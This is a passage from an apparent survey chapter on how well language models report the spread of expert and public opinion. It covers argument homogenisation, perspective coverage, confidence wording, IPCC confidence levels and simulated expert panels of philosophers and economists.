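Contributors to public debates are closer to experts than survey participants are, since editors invite them to write. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,039 short essays from 195 *New York Times* debates and had five language models answer the same questions. Another model extracted each essay's main argument and judged which arguments substantially overlapped.

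Among the human writers, 65.3% of main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% among the models. In a debate on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued that people should keep up essential hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers said something similar. Of the other seven, one argued that ideas of hygiene differ between cultures, and another traced the obsession to nineteenth-century social changes and advertising.

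These figures compare separate essays that each argue one case, so they don't show what a model would include if someone asked it for all the positions. Kim and colleagues came closer to testing this by asking each model for a set of essays that differed as widely as possible, with as many essays as there were human writers. A typical model recovered 50% to 55% of the distinct human arguments, and all five models together recovered 73.9%. The five models' combined essays included 98.1% of the arguments that several writers had made, but only 67.8% of those that one writer had made.

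Between 47.6% and 60.3% of the models' varied arguments matched something a human had written, so validity, like coverage, was about a half. The true validity is probably higher, because each debate had only about five contributors, and someone the editors didn't invite may hold an unmatched argument. The coverage figure may also be too low if editors chose contributors for their differences. Still, the models mostly missed the less common arguments, which in a dispute among specialists are often the minority positions a reader is least likely to find elsewhere.

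Post-training could make this worse. Kim and colleagues tested six automated evaluators, including reward models, which developers use to score answers during post-training. In 59% to 75% of debates, the evaluators preferred essays with a shared main argument over essays with a unique one. Shared arguments may be better on average, and the study didn't measure the arguments' quality independently. But training on such scores will push rare positions out of the answers, regardless of their merit.

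### Fewer distinct claims than a web search

The narrowing also affects factual claims. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2026) measured "epistemic diversity", the variety of claims in a model's outputs. They gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics, split the responses into 70 million claims, and grouped claims with the same meaning.

Their measure builds on entropy, which also describes the spread in repeated answers. If $p_i$ is the share of claims that belong to group $i$, the diversity is

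$$D = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Bigr).$$

$D$ is the number of equally common claims that would give the same entropy. Three claims with equal shares give a $D$ of 3. If one claim has an 80% share and the other two have 10% each, $D$ falls to about 1.9.

Every system was less diverse than the first 40 pages of a Google search on the same topic. Diversity had risen substantially over about three years, though, and it was higher when models retrieved documents before answering. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones, so more capable models may not cover more positions.

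A low $D$ doesn't necessarily mean low coverage, because the variety in forty web pages comes from mistakes and trivia as well as serious positions. $D$ also describes a model's responses to 200 requests, while most readers see only one response. The finding is most useful as evidence for retrieval, since documents can supply positions that a model has learned but rarely includes in its answers.

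### Prompting, combining models and training for coverage

The cheapest way to raise coverage is to ask for it. Fu and colleagues tested this on 2,000 descriptions of social situations, each with a list of at least five perspectives. They used software to estimate how far an answer expressed each perspective on the list. The averages, out of 100, were:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, plain request | 21.0 |
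| Qwen3-8B, asked for multiple perspectives | 27.3 |
| GPT-5.4, asked for multiple perspectives | 39.2 |
| Modular Pluralism | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for coverage | 47.2 |

Asking for multiple perspectives raised the small model's score by about six points. Some of that gain may come from longer answers, since the plain request also limited the model to a single paragraph. The prompt for multiple perspectives included example angles such as "historical, technical, ethical", which are ways to approach a subject, not positions people hold. Asking which positions specialists defend, and who defends them, might work better for an expert question.

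*Modular Pluralism* (2024) tests a more elaborate method that combines several models. Smaller models, each trained on a different community's writing, comment on the user's question, and a main model uses their comments to write one answer. The paper reports that this raised coverage of a set of listed values by 27.8% for one of the two main models tested and 50.3% for the other, compared with the strongest alternative. One alternative was a plain instruction to reflect diverse values and perspectives.

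Which positions appear in the answer depends on which communities have a model. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a system can't restore a perspective that none of its components represents, however it weights those components. For GET, a system with models trained on psychiatry and general practice might never produce the position of a neurologist who disagrees with both fields.

The third method trains one model to cover more perspectives by itself. Fu and colleagues started from a collection of situations, each with perspectives written by a language model and reviewed by people. They removed near-duplicates and used the remaining perspectives as the reference lists. During training, the model writes several answers to each prompt, each listing perspectives and then summarising them in prose for the user. A program scores the answers, and training makes those that score above the group's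 average more likely.

Most of the score is for coverage. The program converts each perspective into numbers that represent its meaning. It pairs a listed perspective with a reference one only if each is the other's closest match and the two are similar enough. It then removes both from the pool, so that one vague sentence can't match several references. For one of the small models, the score on situations with five reference perspectives was 54.6 with this one-to-one pairing and 39.4 without it.

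A smaller part of the score rewards perspectives that differ from one another. When Fu and colleagues left this part out, the model padded its answers to pick up more matches, so they kept getting longer during training. When they gave it as much weight as coverage, the score fell from 54.6 to 43.7.

The scoring has no term for validity, which would be a serious fault when training a model to report expert opinion. The earlier answer lists six positions, four of which match the five real ones. The program gives full marks for coverage of 0.80 or more, and full marks for distinctness if all six positions differ. This answer would then earn the highest possible score for its content, even though it omits one real position and invents two. Multiplying the coverage reward by the fraction of listed positions that match a reference would correct this, provided the reference list is complete. If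 it isn't, the model would learn to leave out real positions that are missing from the list.

The gains are also smaller outside the training data. On the adjusted version of OvertonBench, the trained Qwen3-8B scored 0.428, compared with 0.337 for the same model with a prompt asking for multiple perspectives. GPT-5.4 with such a prompt scored 0.441, so the small model no longer led. Training for coverage clearly helps a small model, but it is unknown whether it would help a large one report the positions in a medical or economic dispute. Testing this would require reference lists drawn from surveys of specialists or from published guidelines.

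### When more coverage makes an answer worse

So far, this section has treated an answer as better when it includes more real positions. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) object that including more perspectives always raises a coverage score but may not improve the answer. Adding one group's perspective can reduce another group's approval, and a longer answer is harder to read.

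They propose judging an answer on a controversial issue by how much people on each side approve of it. Let $s_1(y)$ and $s_2(y)$ be the average approval of answer $y$ on the two sides. An answer is on the Pareto frontier $P$ if no other answer has higher approval on one side without lower approval on the other. The most neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap:

$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in P} \lvert s_1(y) - s_2(y) \rvert.$$

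To test this, 7,434 Americans rated AI answers on 20 issues, including abortion, gun control and school vouchers. Some answers were what five models wrote by default. Others, all from GPT-5.4, argued one side or gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence on the trade-offs. Approval runs from 0 to 1:

| Answer from GPT-5.4 | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side |
|---|---|---|
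| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| A paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Including the other side lowered approval by about six points on average. When people were asked whether the answer was fair, the balanced answer lost at most two points. It came closest to the ideal of high and equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues.

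The objection has more force on some issues than the average suggests. When the answer also gave the other side, conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion, and liberals' approval fell by 14% on moving police funding to social services. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin". Complaints about false balance were rare, but more common for balanced answers than for others.

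OvertonBench found a hint of the same tension. People in another study had tended to judge the models with higher coverage on the political questions as more politically slanted, with a correlation of 0.41. The comparison included only seven models, too few to rule out chance.

Approval is a reasonable standard for the questions Stray and colleagues chose. They looked for disputes about values, such as whether to tax carbon, and avoided disputes about facts, such as whether the climate is changing. Balancing approval could do harm on a factual question. People who reject human-caused warming would probably approve less of an answer that reports near-unanimity among climate scientists, and a developer could raise their approval by making the scientists sound more divided. A report of expert opinion shouldn't drop or soften a real position because readers dislike it.

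The point about length applies to expert disagreement as much as to politics. An answer with a paragraph for each of nine positions is complete, but few patients will finish it. Shorter answers can still have good coverage. In Fu and colleagues' tests, summaries from the smaller trained models averaged 314 to 349 tokens, less than half the 784 for Modular Pluralism, but covered more of the reference perspectives. A model could state each position and its main reason in one sentence, then offer more on any that the reader asks about.

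## Whether the answer gives each position its true share of support

An answer about GET can describe the positions of NICE, the critics and IQWiG without telling a patient which one most specialists hold. To tell her, a model has to give the level of support for each position, as a number or at least a word such as "most". It can easily give the wrong number, because three different quantities look alike.

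Suppose 100 specialists answer a survey on whether a new drug slows a disease. Ninety say it does, so the share of experts who hold that view is 90%, but all ninety rely on the same small trial. A panel reviewing the evidence might express only medium confidence in the claim, because one small trial is weak evidence however many people accept it. A model that has the survey in its prompt could be 99% sure that "most specialists think it works" is the right answer. All three assessments are reasonable, but a reader who sees "99%" will probably take it for the chance that the drug works.

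The word "calibration" can cause confusion here. Machine-learning researchers usually call a model calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, which has little to do with how people divide. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) mentions an item on which people split 60 to 40. A model that gives the majority's answer with 100% confidence has, by the usual definition, no calibration error on that item. But a reader who took the 100% as the level of agreement would miss the 40% who disagreed.

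### How far a reported split is from the real one

Suppose experts divide 60/30/10 between three positions and a model reports 90/8/2. The simplest measure of the error is the total variation distance, which adds up the gaps and halves the sum:

$$d = \tfrac12 \sum_k |p_k - q_k| = \tfrac12\,(0.30 + 0.22 + 0.08) = 0.30,$$

where $p_k$ is the real share of position $k$ and $q_k$ the reported one. The result means that 30% of the experts would have to change their minds to make the report true.

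The report also makes the field look more united than it is. Its entropy is 0.54 bits, equivalent to about 1.5 equally common positions, while the real split has an entropy of 1.30 bits, equivalent to about 2.5.

Neither measure is enough alone. These three reports are equally far from the real split by total variation distance, but they go wrong in different ways:

| Reported split | Total variation distance | Entropy (bits) | Jensen–Shannon distance |
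|---|---|---|---|
| 90/8/2 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| 90/10/0 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 30/60/10 | 0.30 | 1.30 | 0.27 |

The second report drops a position entirely. The third has exactly the right entropy and names the wrong majority.

The last column is a measure that Lee, An and Thorne (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?*, used alongside total variation distance. It compares both splits with their midpoint, $m = (p+q)/2$:

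$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_k p_k \log_2\frac{p_k}{m_k} + \tfrac12\sum_k q_k \log_2\frac{q_k}{m_k}}.$$

This measure rightly penalises the report that drops a position. But it also ranks the report with the wrong majority as the best of the three, which few readers would accept. A test of expert reporting should therefore check separately whether the model correctly identifies the position with the most support.

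### Three ways to get shares from a model

One way is repeated sampling, asking the same question many times and counting the answers. Lee and colleagues drew up to 500 answers per question. Fewer draws take less computation but give noisier estimates. If a model gives some answer 60% of the time, an estimate from ten draws will typically be off by about 15 percentage points, and one from 100 draws by about 5.

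Another method is to read the word probabilities directly. The researcher labels the options A, B and C and looks up the probability the model gives each letter as the next token. This needs only one run, but some companies don't release the probabilities, and others release only the few highest. For one-letter answers at a temperature of 1, the two methods should agree over many samples, since sampling draws from these same probabilities.

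The third is to ask for percentages, as in "What share of this group would choose each option?"

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared these approaches on survey questions about politics, culture and books, for groups such as Democrats and Republicans. In place of repeated sampling, they had the model write a string of 30 answers in one go, as if 30 members of the group had replied. These are the average total variation distances from the real survey results, so lower is better:

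| Model | Stated percentages | String of 30 answers | Word probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not reported |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

The word probabilities did worse than giving every option an equal share, which would have produced a distance of 0.363. They put too much weight on one or two answers. When Meister and colleagues flattened GPT-4's probabilities by adjusting the temperature, its distance fell to 0.273, but the same correction barely helped Llama. The strings of answers are also at a disadvantage, because even 30 answers drawn at random from the real split would differ from it by 0.115 on average.

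The researchers also told the model a biased coin's chance of landing heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The probabilities it gave to "H" and "T" were far from the stated chance. It came much closer when it stated the chances or wrote out 30 flips. So a model can have accurate information about a split and still not answer in those proportions.

Ni and colleagues got a similar result with newer models. Having a model state percentages beat sampling its answer ten times in 92.5% of 120 matched comparisons on randomly chosen items, and in 98.3% on items that strongly divided people. The comparison was a little unfair to sampling because the sampling prompt asked which label people were most likely to choose, so a perfect model would give the majority's label all ten times.

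Stated percentages also suit a report of expert opinion better because they show every reader how experts are split. A distributionally pluralistic model shows each reader only one side, even if its answers overall match that split.

But these tests used surveys of the public. A model may have seen many polls of Democrats and far fewer of neurologists. Even the best average distance, 0.226, is about three quarters of the error in the 90/8/2 example. The model should look up a poll of experts if one exists. If there is none, as with GET, a model can still produce three percentages that add up to 100, and readers can't tell from the percentages alone that they are guesses.

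### The IPCC's confidence scale

Climate science has few detailed polls but a large record of findings with stated levels of confidence. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out how the IPCC's author teams should choose those levels. The team first rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency. It then rates agreement as low, medium or high. It uses the two ratings to choose one of five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high".

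No formula converts the ratings for evidence and agreement into a confidence level, and teams may give different levels to the same pair of ratings, as long as confidence tends to rise with both. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should report only the two ratings. According to the guidance, confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically". Probabilities have a separate scale, on which "likely" means a chance of 66–100% and "very likely" 90–100%.

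Climate scientists might all accept a "medium confidence" finding on thin evidence, or they might be split over a large body of good studies, so the label doesn't show what share of them accept it. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey of IPCC authors in which confidence rose more with the strength of the evidence than with agreement. When evidence was robust but agreement low, 14% of respondents would not have assigned any confidence level. To describe how scientists divide, a model should use the report's agreement rating, if it prints one, and should not infer agreement from the confidence level.

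The procedure can also hide differences within the author team. Mastrandrea and colleagues note that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident, and suggest members write down their own assessments before the discussion. Those individual assessments would be closer to a spread of expert opinion than the level the team finally agrees on.

### Whether models know how confident the IPCC is

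In *CLIMATEX*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) tested this with 8,094 sentences from the three main volumes of the latest IPCC assessment. Each sentence ends with a confidence level in brackets. In a test set of 300 sentences, they hid the level and asked models to supply it. "Very low" almost never appears, so the models chose from four levels, and random guessing would get 25% right.

GPT-4 did best, scoring 47.0% with four worked examples in the prompt and 44.3% without them. Three people with no climate expertise averaged about 36%. All three models in the study overstated confidence in the statements that the IPCC had marked low or medium, so a reader who relied on them would trust those findings more than climate scientists do.

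Some of the successes probably came from recall. The volume on physical science came out before GPT-3.5's training data ended, and the other two came out afterwards. When the true level went up by one step, GPT-3.5's average guess rose by 0.44 of a step on the earlier volume but only 0.19 on the later ones. But the volumes also cover different subjects, and the model may have seen more writing about physics than about adaptation or policy.

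Scores hardly improved over the next two years, unless the model could search:

| System | Correct on the 300 statements |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with worked examples (2023) | 47.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 48.7% |
| Best of four OpenAI models, up to GPT-4.5-preview (2025) | 51.3% |
| Small classifier trained on the other 7,794 statements | 53.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search (2025) | 89.3% |

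The OpenAI figure is from *LLMs Performance Evaluation* (2025). The last two rows and the Gemini 2.5 Pro score without search are from *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025). Gemini leads GPT-4 by five statements. Models from 2026 may do better.

The jump to 89.3% is weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems, because the IPCC's reports are online with the confidence levels printed in them, and the search may have found the answer there. The 2025 study reports no check for this. Finding the IPCC's own label is still what the model should do for someone who wants to know how confident the IPCC is. But the result is little guide to how well models would do on subjects where no institution has published its confidence.

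Longer reasoning didn't make up for the missing information. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 41.7% with no thinking, 45.0% with a little, 35.7% with a limit of 768 tokens, and 41.7% at the maximum. The early gain amounts to ten statements and could be luck. The model also became more overconfident. Its average confidence went from 6% too high with no thinking to 21% too high with a limit of 384 tokens, and overconfidence also grew on a second dataset, which contains expert ratings of whether substances cause cancer.

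Models judge expert confidence more accurately when they can read the evidence. Lu (2025), in *Can Reasoning LLMs Synthesize Complex Climate Statements?*, paired 612 IPCC conclusions with the text that led up to them and asked models to rate the confidence in each as low, medium or high. DeepSeek-R1 got 66% right with the evidence and 57% without it, while GPT-4o got 58% and 41%. These scores are less impressive than they look, because about 55% of the conclusions were marked "high", so a program that always answered "high" would nearly match GPT-4o's score with the evidence. Unlike such a program, the models did recognise low and medium confidence some of the time. Their accuracy also fell when Lu withheld the evidence, so they weren't relying on memory alone.

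### What post-training does to the spread

If word probabilities are too concentrated, post-training is a likely cause. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, studied what happens to the variety that answers lose in post-training. They put 434 yes-or-no questions on disputed topics to a small version of Llama 2, five times each, before and after post-training. GPT-4 then classified each answer as "yes", "no", "both" or "other".

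Before post-training, most answers that addressed the question picked a side, and the side often changed between attempts. After post-training, the answers were much more consistent and about eleven times as long, and many more of them presented both sides. In a second test, on open-ended questions from online forums, the original model's answers rarely contained anything useful that the post-trained model's answer left out. The variety had largely moved from many short answers into one long one, which in Sorensen and colleagues' terms made the model less distributionally pluralistic and more Overton-pluralistic.

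An answer of "both" covers the two positions but doesn't show how much support each has. One question was whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and giving both sides equal room on that question is false balance.

Later work suggests that some of the variety does disappear. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that models wrote a much narrower range of stories after post-training, and that larger models lost more variety. A story can't present both sides, so merging several answers into one wouldn't explain this loss. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares two versions of a model that were trained in the same three stages. The version built for reasoning lost its variety in the first stage, when it learned to imitate example answers. The other kept more until the second stage, when it learned from comparisons between better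 and worse answers. These measurements can detect narrowing but can't identify which perspectives were lost.

Raters can cause narrowing without taking sides. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues (2025) that raters favour answers to which the original model already gave a high probability, even among equally correct ones. The formula for post-training shows what this does. Suppose the score for an answer $y$ includes a bonus of $\alpha \log p_0(y)$, and nothing else distinguishes the answers. The new probability is then proportional to

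$$p_0(y)\,e^{\alpha \log p_0(y)/\beta} = p_0(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}.$$

If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, training squares the probabilities and rescales them, so a 60/30/10 split becomes 78/20/2. Halving the temperature would have the same effect. The position with the least support loses most of its share only because it is less familiar.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also describes models whose answers are too varied, and finds that further training on examples from the target group brings the spread closer to the target, whether it started too narrow or too wide. A developer could try this with polls of experts. It might work well on the polled questions, but that wouldn't show that the model can get the split right on questions nobody has polled.

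### Reasoning models and human disagreement

Many recent models have also gone through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding problems, and training reinforces the reasoning that led to correct answers. Because each problem has one right answer, this could teach a model to look for a single right answer to questions that don't have one.

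Ni and colleagues tested this by comparing DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models with ordinary assistants built on the same underlying models. The task was to predict what share of human annotators had given a piece of text a certain label, for instance whether a post was hateful, which emotion it expressed, or which of two chatbot replies was better. On the items that divided people most, these were the average gaps between the predicted and real shares, taken over five datasets:

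| | No examples in the prompt | Five examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, answers directly | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary model, reasons first | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Model trained with verifiable rewards | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The reasoning models did worse than ordinary models that reasoned before answering. Reasoning doesn't seem to be the cause, since it helped the ordinary models when the prompt had no examples, and forcing the reasoning models to reason for longer rarely made a significant difference. The shortfall was also modest, since without examples the reasoning models did slightly better on average than ordinary models that answered straight away.

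Ni and colleagues read 40 cases on which the two kinds of model differed and found a likely reason. The reasoning models' output mostly focused on the labelling instructions and was based on the assumption that everyone would apply them in the same way, while the ordinary models' output included more about how people's backgrounds might lead them to different labels.

Annotators resemble experts only in part. An annotator reacts to a post after reading it for a few seconds, and two annotators may differ because of their upbringing or because one was tired. Specialists form their views over years and publish their reasons, so a model can often use published work to report how they divide instead of guessing. Annotators' shares are also noisy, since a 60/40 split can come from only five people. If 60% of everyone would choose a label, the share among five will typically be off by about 22 percentage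 points.

The physicians in HealthBench fall in between, since they were experts doing an annotator's job. A reasoning model could plausibly repeat the mistake it made about annotators and assume that every doctor who reads the GET trials must draw the same conclusion. But nobody has yet run this comparison on a poll of specialists.

Ni and colleagues also found that small models trained on thousands of human labels beat the best large model on four of the five sets of divisive items, a result that may matter more to developers. On the chatbot replies, the gap was 0.09 for the small model and 0.18 for the best large one. Training on real counts of opinion seems to help more than using a bigger model, but such counts are scarce for experts.

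### What "likely" means to models and readers

Without a count, a model has to describe the level of support in words. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of 11 expressions of probability, and compared the results with a summary of 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but gave somewhat higher numbers for most of the others.

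The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among models and 37 among people. The human average is misleading because people's answers cluster near zero and near fifty. If a model writes that serious harm from GET is "possible", some patients will think it hardly ever happens and others will think it happens about half the time.

The meaning of a word like "likely" also depends on context. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people read the same word as a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are severe. Petridis and colleagues cite work by Belem and colleagues in which models gave an expression a higher probability when it was attached to a statement the model treated as true, an effect much larger than in people. A model summarising a specialist who calls a treatment "likely" to work could therefore overstate or understate the specialist's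 confidence, depending on whether the model's training favours the treatment.

How models use these words is a separate problem from how they interpret them. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected the values people gave to 115 expressions and used them to convert the wording of models' answers into confidence scores. In seven of eight tests, the scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. But on school mathematics problems, GPT-4o's scores did worse than chance, so its wording tended to be more confident when its answers were wrong.

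One remedy is to assign a probability to each expression of confidence, such as "likely", based on the model's record of correct and incorrect answers. If each answer contained one such expression, the best probability for "likely" would be the fraction of "likely" answers that were correct. This helps software that monitors the model, but not a patient, who still interprets "likely" in her own way.

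Official definitions don't remove the problem either. When Kause and colleagues asked IPCC authors for the range of probabilities that terms such as "likely" express, their answers only partly matched the IPCC's table. The ranges were wider when the term appeared in a sentence from a report, and when it came with "medium confidence" instead of "high confidence".

Numbers avoid this translation, and Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a probability range to a word whenever there is enough information to give one. People can also take a number in, as the 27-country test with the 97% figure showed. The main risk is that the reader won't know what the number measures. "70%" could be the share of specialists, the chance that a treatment works or the model's confidence in its own answer, so the model should name the group and the question each time. On the minimum wage, it could write:

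In a University of Chicago poll of prominent economists, 38% agreed that a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, 36% disagreed and 27% were uncertain.

A finding that the IPCC holds with medium confidence comes with no such count, so the model should report the IPCC's label and not convert it into a number.

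## Simulating a panel of experts with a language model

A researcher can use a language model to simulate a poll of specialists when nobody has polled the real ones. The researcher writes a short description of each panel member, real or invented, and puts each description in a separate prompt with the question and a fixed list of answers. The model answers each prompt as the person described, and the researcher counts the answers. If a human panel has answered the same question, the researcher can compare the two sets of answers. Telling a model to answer as a described person is called persona prompting, and researchers often call the resulting panel a silicon sample.

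In a simulated panel, each answer is a guess about one person, and the researcher adds up the guesses to estimate how the group splits. Asking a model directly what share of specialists hold a view produces only one estimate for the whole group. A panel takes more work, but the same simulated people can answer many questions, so a researcher can see which views go together and how one specialism differs from another.

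### 277 simulated philosophers

Shi and Haupt tested the method by simulating 277 real philosophers with profiles on PhilPeople, an online directory. Their prompt told the model that it was a professional philosopher at a certain institution. The prompt gave the place and year of the philosopher's PhD, up to five specialisms and up to eight other interests, but not the philosopher's name or views. The model then chose from options such as "Accept: physicalism" on each of 100 questions from the PhilPapers survey. They tested seven models, one of which was a retrained copy of another.

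Shi and Haupt converted the answers to a scale from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept), with the five positions 0.25 apart. Among the human philosophers, the variance per question averaged 0.062. This corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a typical philosopher was about one position away from the average answer. The models' variances ranged from 0.026 for GPT-5.1 to 0.043 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so by standard deviation their answers were 65% to 83% as spread out as the human ones. On ten questions, Claude assigned the same answer to every philosopher.

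The models also tied people's views too closely to their specialisms. When GPT-5.1 played philosophers of biology, it nearly always gave them the biological view of personal identity, roughly that a person is a living organism and lasts as long as that organism does. The correlation was 0.93, while the full human survey found no significant link between the two. The strongest correlation between a specialism and a view that Shi and Haupt report from that survey is 0.29. The model may have linked the two only because they share the word "biology".

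The models exaggerated other links that were real. In the full survey, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason. In the models' answers, the gap averaged 69 points.

Comparing 0.93 with 0.29 probably overstates the difference, because 0.29 looks too low for the human maximum. In the survey, the gap on theism between philosophers of religion and other respondents implies a correlation of about 0.4. GPT-5.1's correlation for the same link was 0.88, still roughly double the human figure.

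### How much the design of the test explains

Shi and Haupt ran every model at temperature 0, where the program always picks the most likely answer. This alone can remove variety. If $Y$ is a person's answer and $x$ the description in the prompt, the variance of the answers has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}\bigl(E[Y \mid x]\bigr) + E\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid x)\bigr].$$

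Disagreement among experts comes partly from differences between people with different descriptions and partly from differences among people with the same description. At temperature 0, the model gives the same answer for everyone with the same description, so it shows none of the second kind of disagreement, however much it has learned about philosophers.

Temperature 0 can also create stereotypes. Suppose 55% of specialists in a field accept a view and 45% of other philosophers do. With groups of equal size, the correlation between specialism and view is 0.10. At temperature 0, a model with exactly the right probabilities would answer "accept" for every specialist and "reject" for everyone else, which gives a correlation of 1. Shi and Haupt leave higher temperatures to future work, so we can't tell how much of the 0.93 comes from the temperature setting rather than from what the model has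 learned.

The human data is incomplete too, with about 81% of the possible answers missing, leaving about 53 per question. Shi and Haupt assume that philosophers skipped questions outside their expertise and that skipping didn't depend on their views. If philosophers instead skipped questions on which they were undecided, the remaining answers are more spread out than the group's real opinions, and the models look worse than they should. Between 30% and 64% of the models' data was also missing.

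Few of the 277 belonged to any one specialism. Each comparison that Shi and Haupt use to identify false stereotypes includes fewer than five specialists, too few to show that a link is absent. In this sample, specialists in ancient philosophy were only 2 points more likely to favour the Aristotelian view, but the full survey shows that the real gap is much larger. Small samples can also produce strong correlations by chance. The highest correlation in the sample was 0.57, but with 53 answers per question, the largest of 9,000 random correlations would be around 0.5.

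So the models' panels were too uniform in this test, but a fairer test might find a smaller shortfall.

### Training on real philosophers' answers

Shi and Haupt also tried to improve one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, by training it on 3,434 answers from the 2009 survey. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers and raises the probability of one relative to the other. In each pair, the favoured answer was the position a philosopher had taken, and the other was its opposite.

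The retrained model better reproduced how strongly answers to different questions correlate, with a measure of the mismatch in correlation sizes falling by 60%. It improved much less at getting the right pairs of questions to correlate, where its score rose from 0.064 to 0.083 out of 1. Its answers also became less varied. The variance per question fell from 0.042 to 0.028, and the number of questions that every simulated philosopher answered the same way rose from 7 to 15.

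The training method may be partly responsible. Suppose a share $p$ of philosophers with the same description accept a view and the rest reject it. Training on these pairs pushes the model towards

$$\frac{\pi(\text{accept})}{\pi(\text{reject})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{accept})}{\pi_0(\text{reject})}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ and $\pi$ are the probabilities before and after training and $\beta$ is the penalty for drifting from the original model. Shi and Haupt set $\beta$ to 0.1, so the last factor is raised to the tenth power. A 60/40 split among philosophers then multiplies the odds of "accept" by about 58. Their training was too short to get that far, but it pulled in that direction. A developer who wants to keep the spread could use a larger $\beta$ or train the model to predict the answers' frequencies.

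### Fifteen models and the Clark Center's economists

*Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compared models with the economists polled by the Clark Center, using 45,983 responses to 885 propositions from 2011 to 2026. The panel consisted of 15 models rather than a set of personas, and each model got the same instruction to answer as "an expert academic economist", again at temperature 0.

The models chose the economists' most common answer on 45% to 65% of propositions. The economists themselves gave that answer 52% of the time, and 13 of the 15 models did so more often. Most models also chose an answer within one step of the most common one, on a five-step scale, at least 88% of the time.

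The models hardly ever took a strong position, though. The economists chose "strongly agree" in 13.1% of their responses and the models in 0.1%. The models still reported more confidence, averaging 7.5 out of 10 against the economists' 5.8. They also agreed with one another far more than economists do:

| Propositions | Two economists give the same answer | Two models give the same answer |
|---|---|---|
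| All | 39.1% | 69.4% |
| Third with the least disagreement among economists | 46.5% | 79.6% |
| Third with the most disagreement among economists | 31.2% | 61.0% |

Using models from different companies barely helped. Two models from the same company agreed 70.8% of the time, and two from different companies 69.2%.

Agreement among the models is a problem only if someone treats them as members of a panel. If all 15 had named the economists' most common answer every time, they would have agreed 100% of the time, and each would have been a good source for the majority view. But a reader who asked five assistants about the minimum wage and got the same answer from four might conclude that about 80% of economists agree, when the real panel split almost evenly.

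Models don't always converge like this. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) gave models descriptions of experts, had them answer security surveys as those experts, and found that different models rarely gave similar responses, even with the same descriptions and prompts. The six human experts in that study also differed widely, but the models' answers were only weakly aligned with theirs. A simulated panel with varied answers may therefore still misrepresent the positions that real experts hold.

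Many of the Clark Center's older results are online, so a model could have seen them in training. To test whether this mattered, Gürdal and Torul looked for a jump in errors on propositions published just after a model's training data ended. They could test only two models, both old, because too few propositions had been published after the newer models' training data ended. Gemini 1.5 Pro's average error rose by about 0.21 of a step, a jump that would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Claude 3 Haiku's error didn't rise detectably. This is some evidence that Gemini 1.5 Pro relied on remembered material, but we can't conclude much about current models from it.

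The models' errors depended more clearly on disagreement among the economists than on the date of the proposition. The models did worse on recent propositions, but about 74% of that decline disappeared once Gürdal and Torul accounted for how divided and uncertain the economists were. Some of the link between disagreement and error comes from the scoring, since many economists also reject the most common answer to a divided question. Even so, the models' answers are least useful on the questions for which someone would want a panel.

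### Finance chiefs and their past answers

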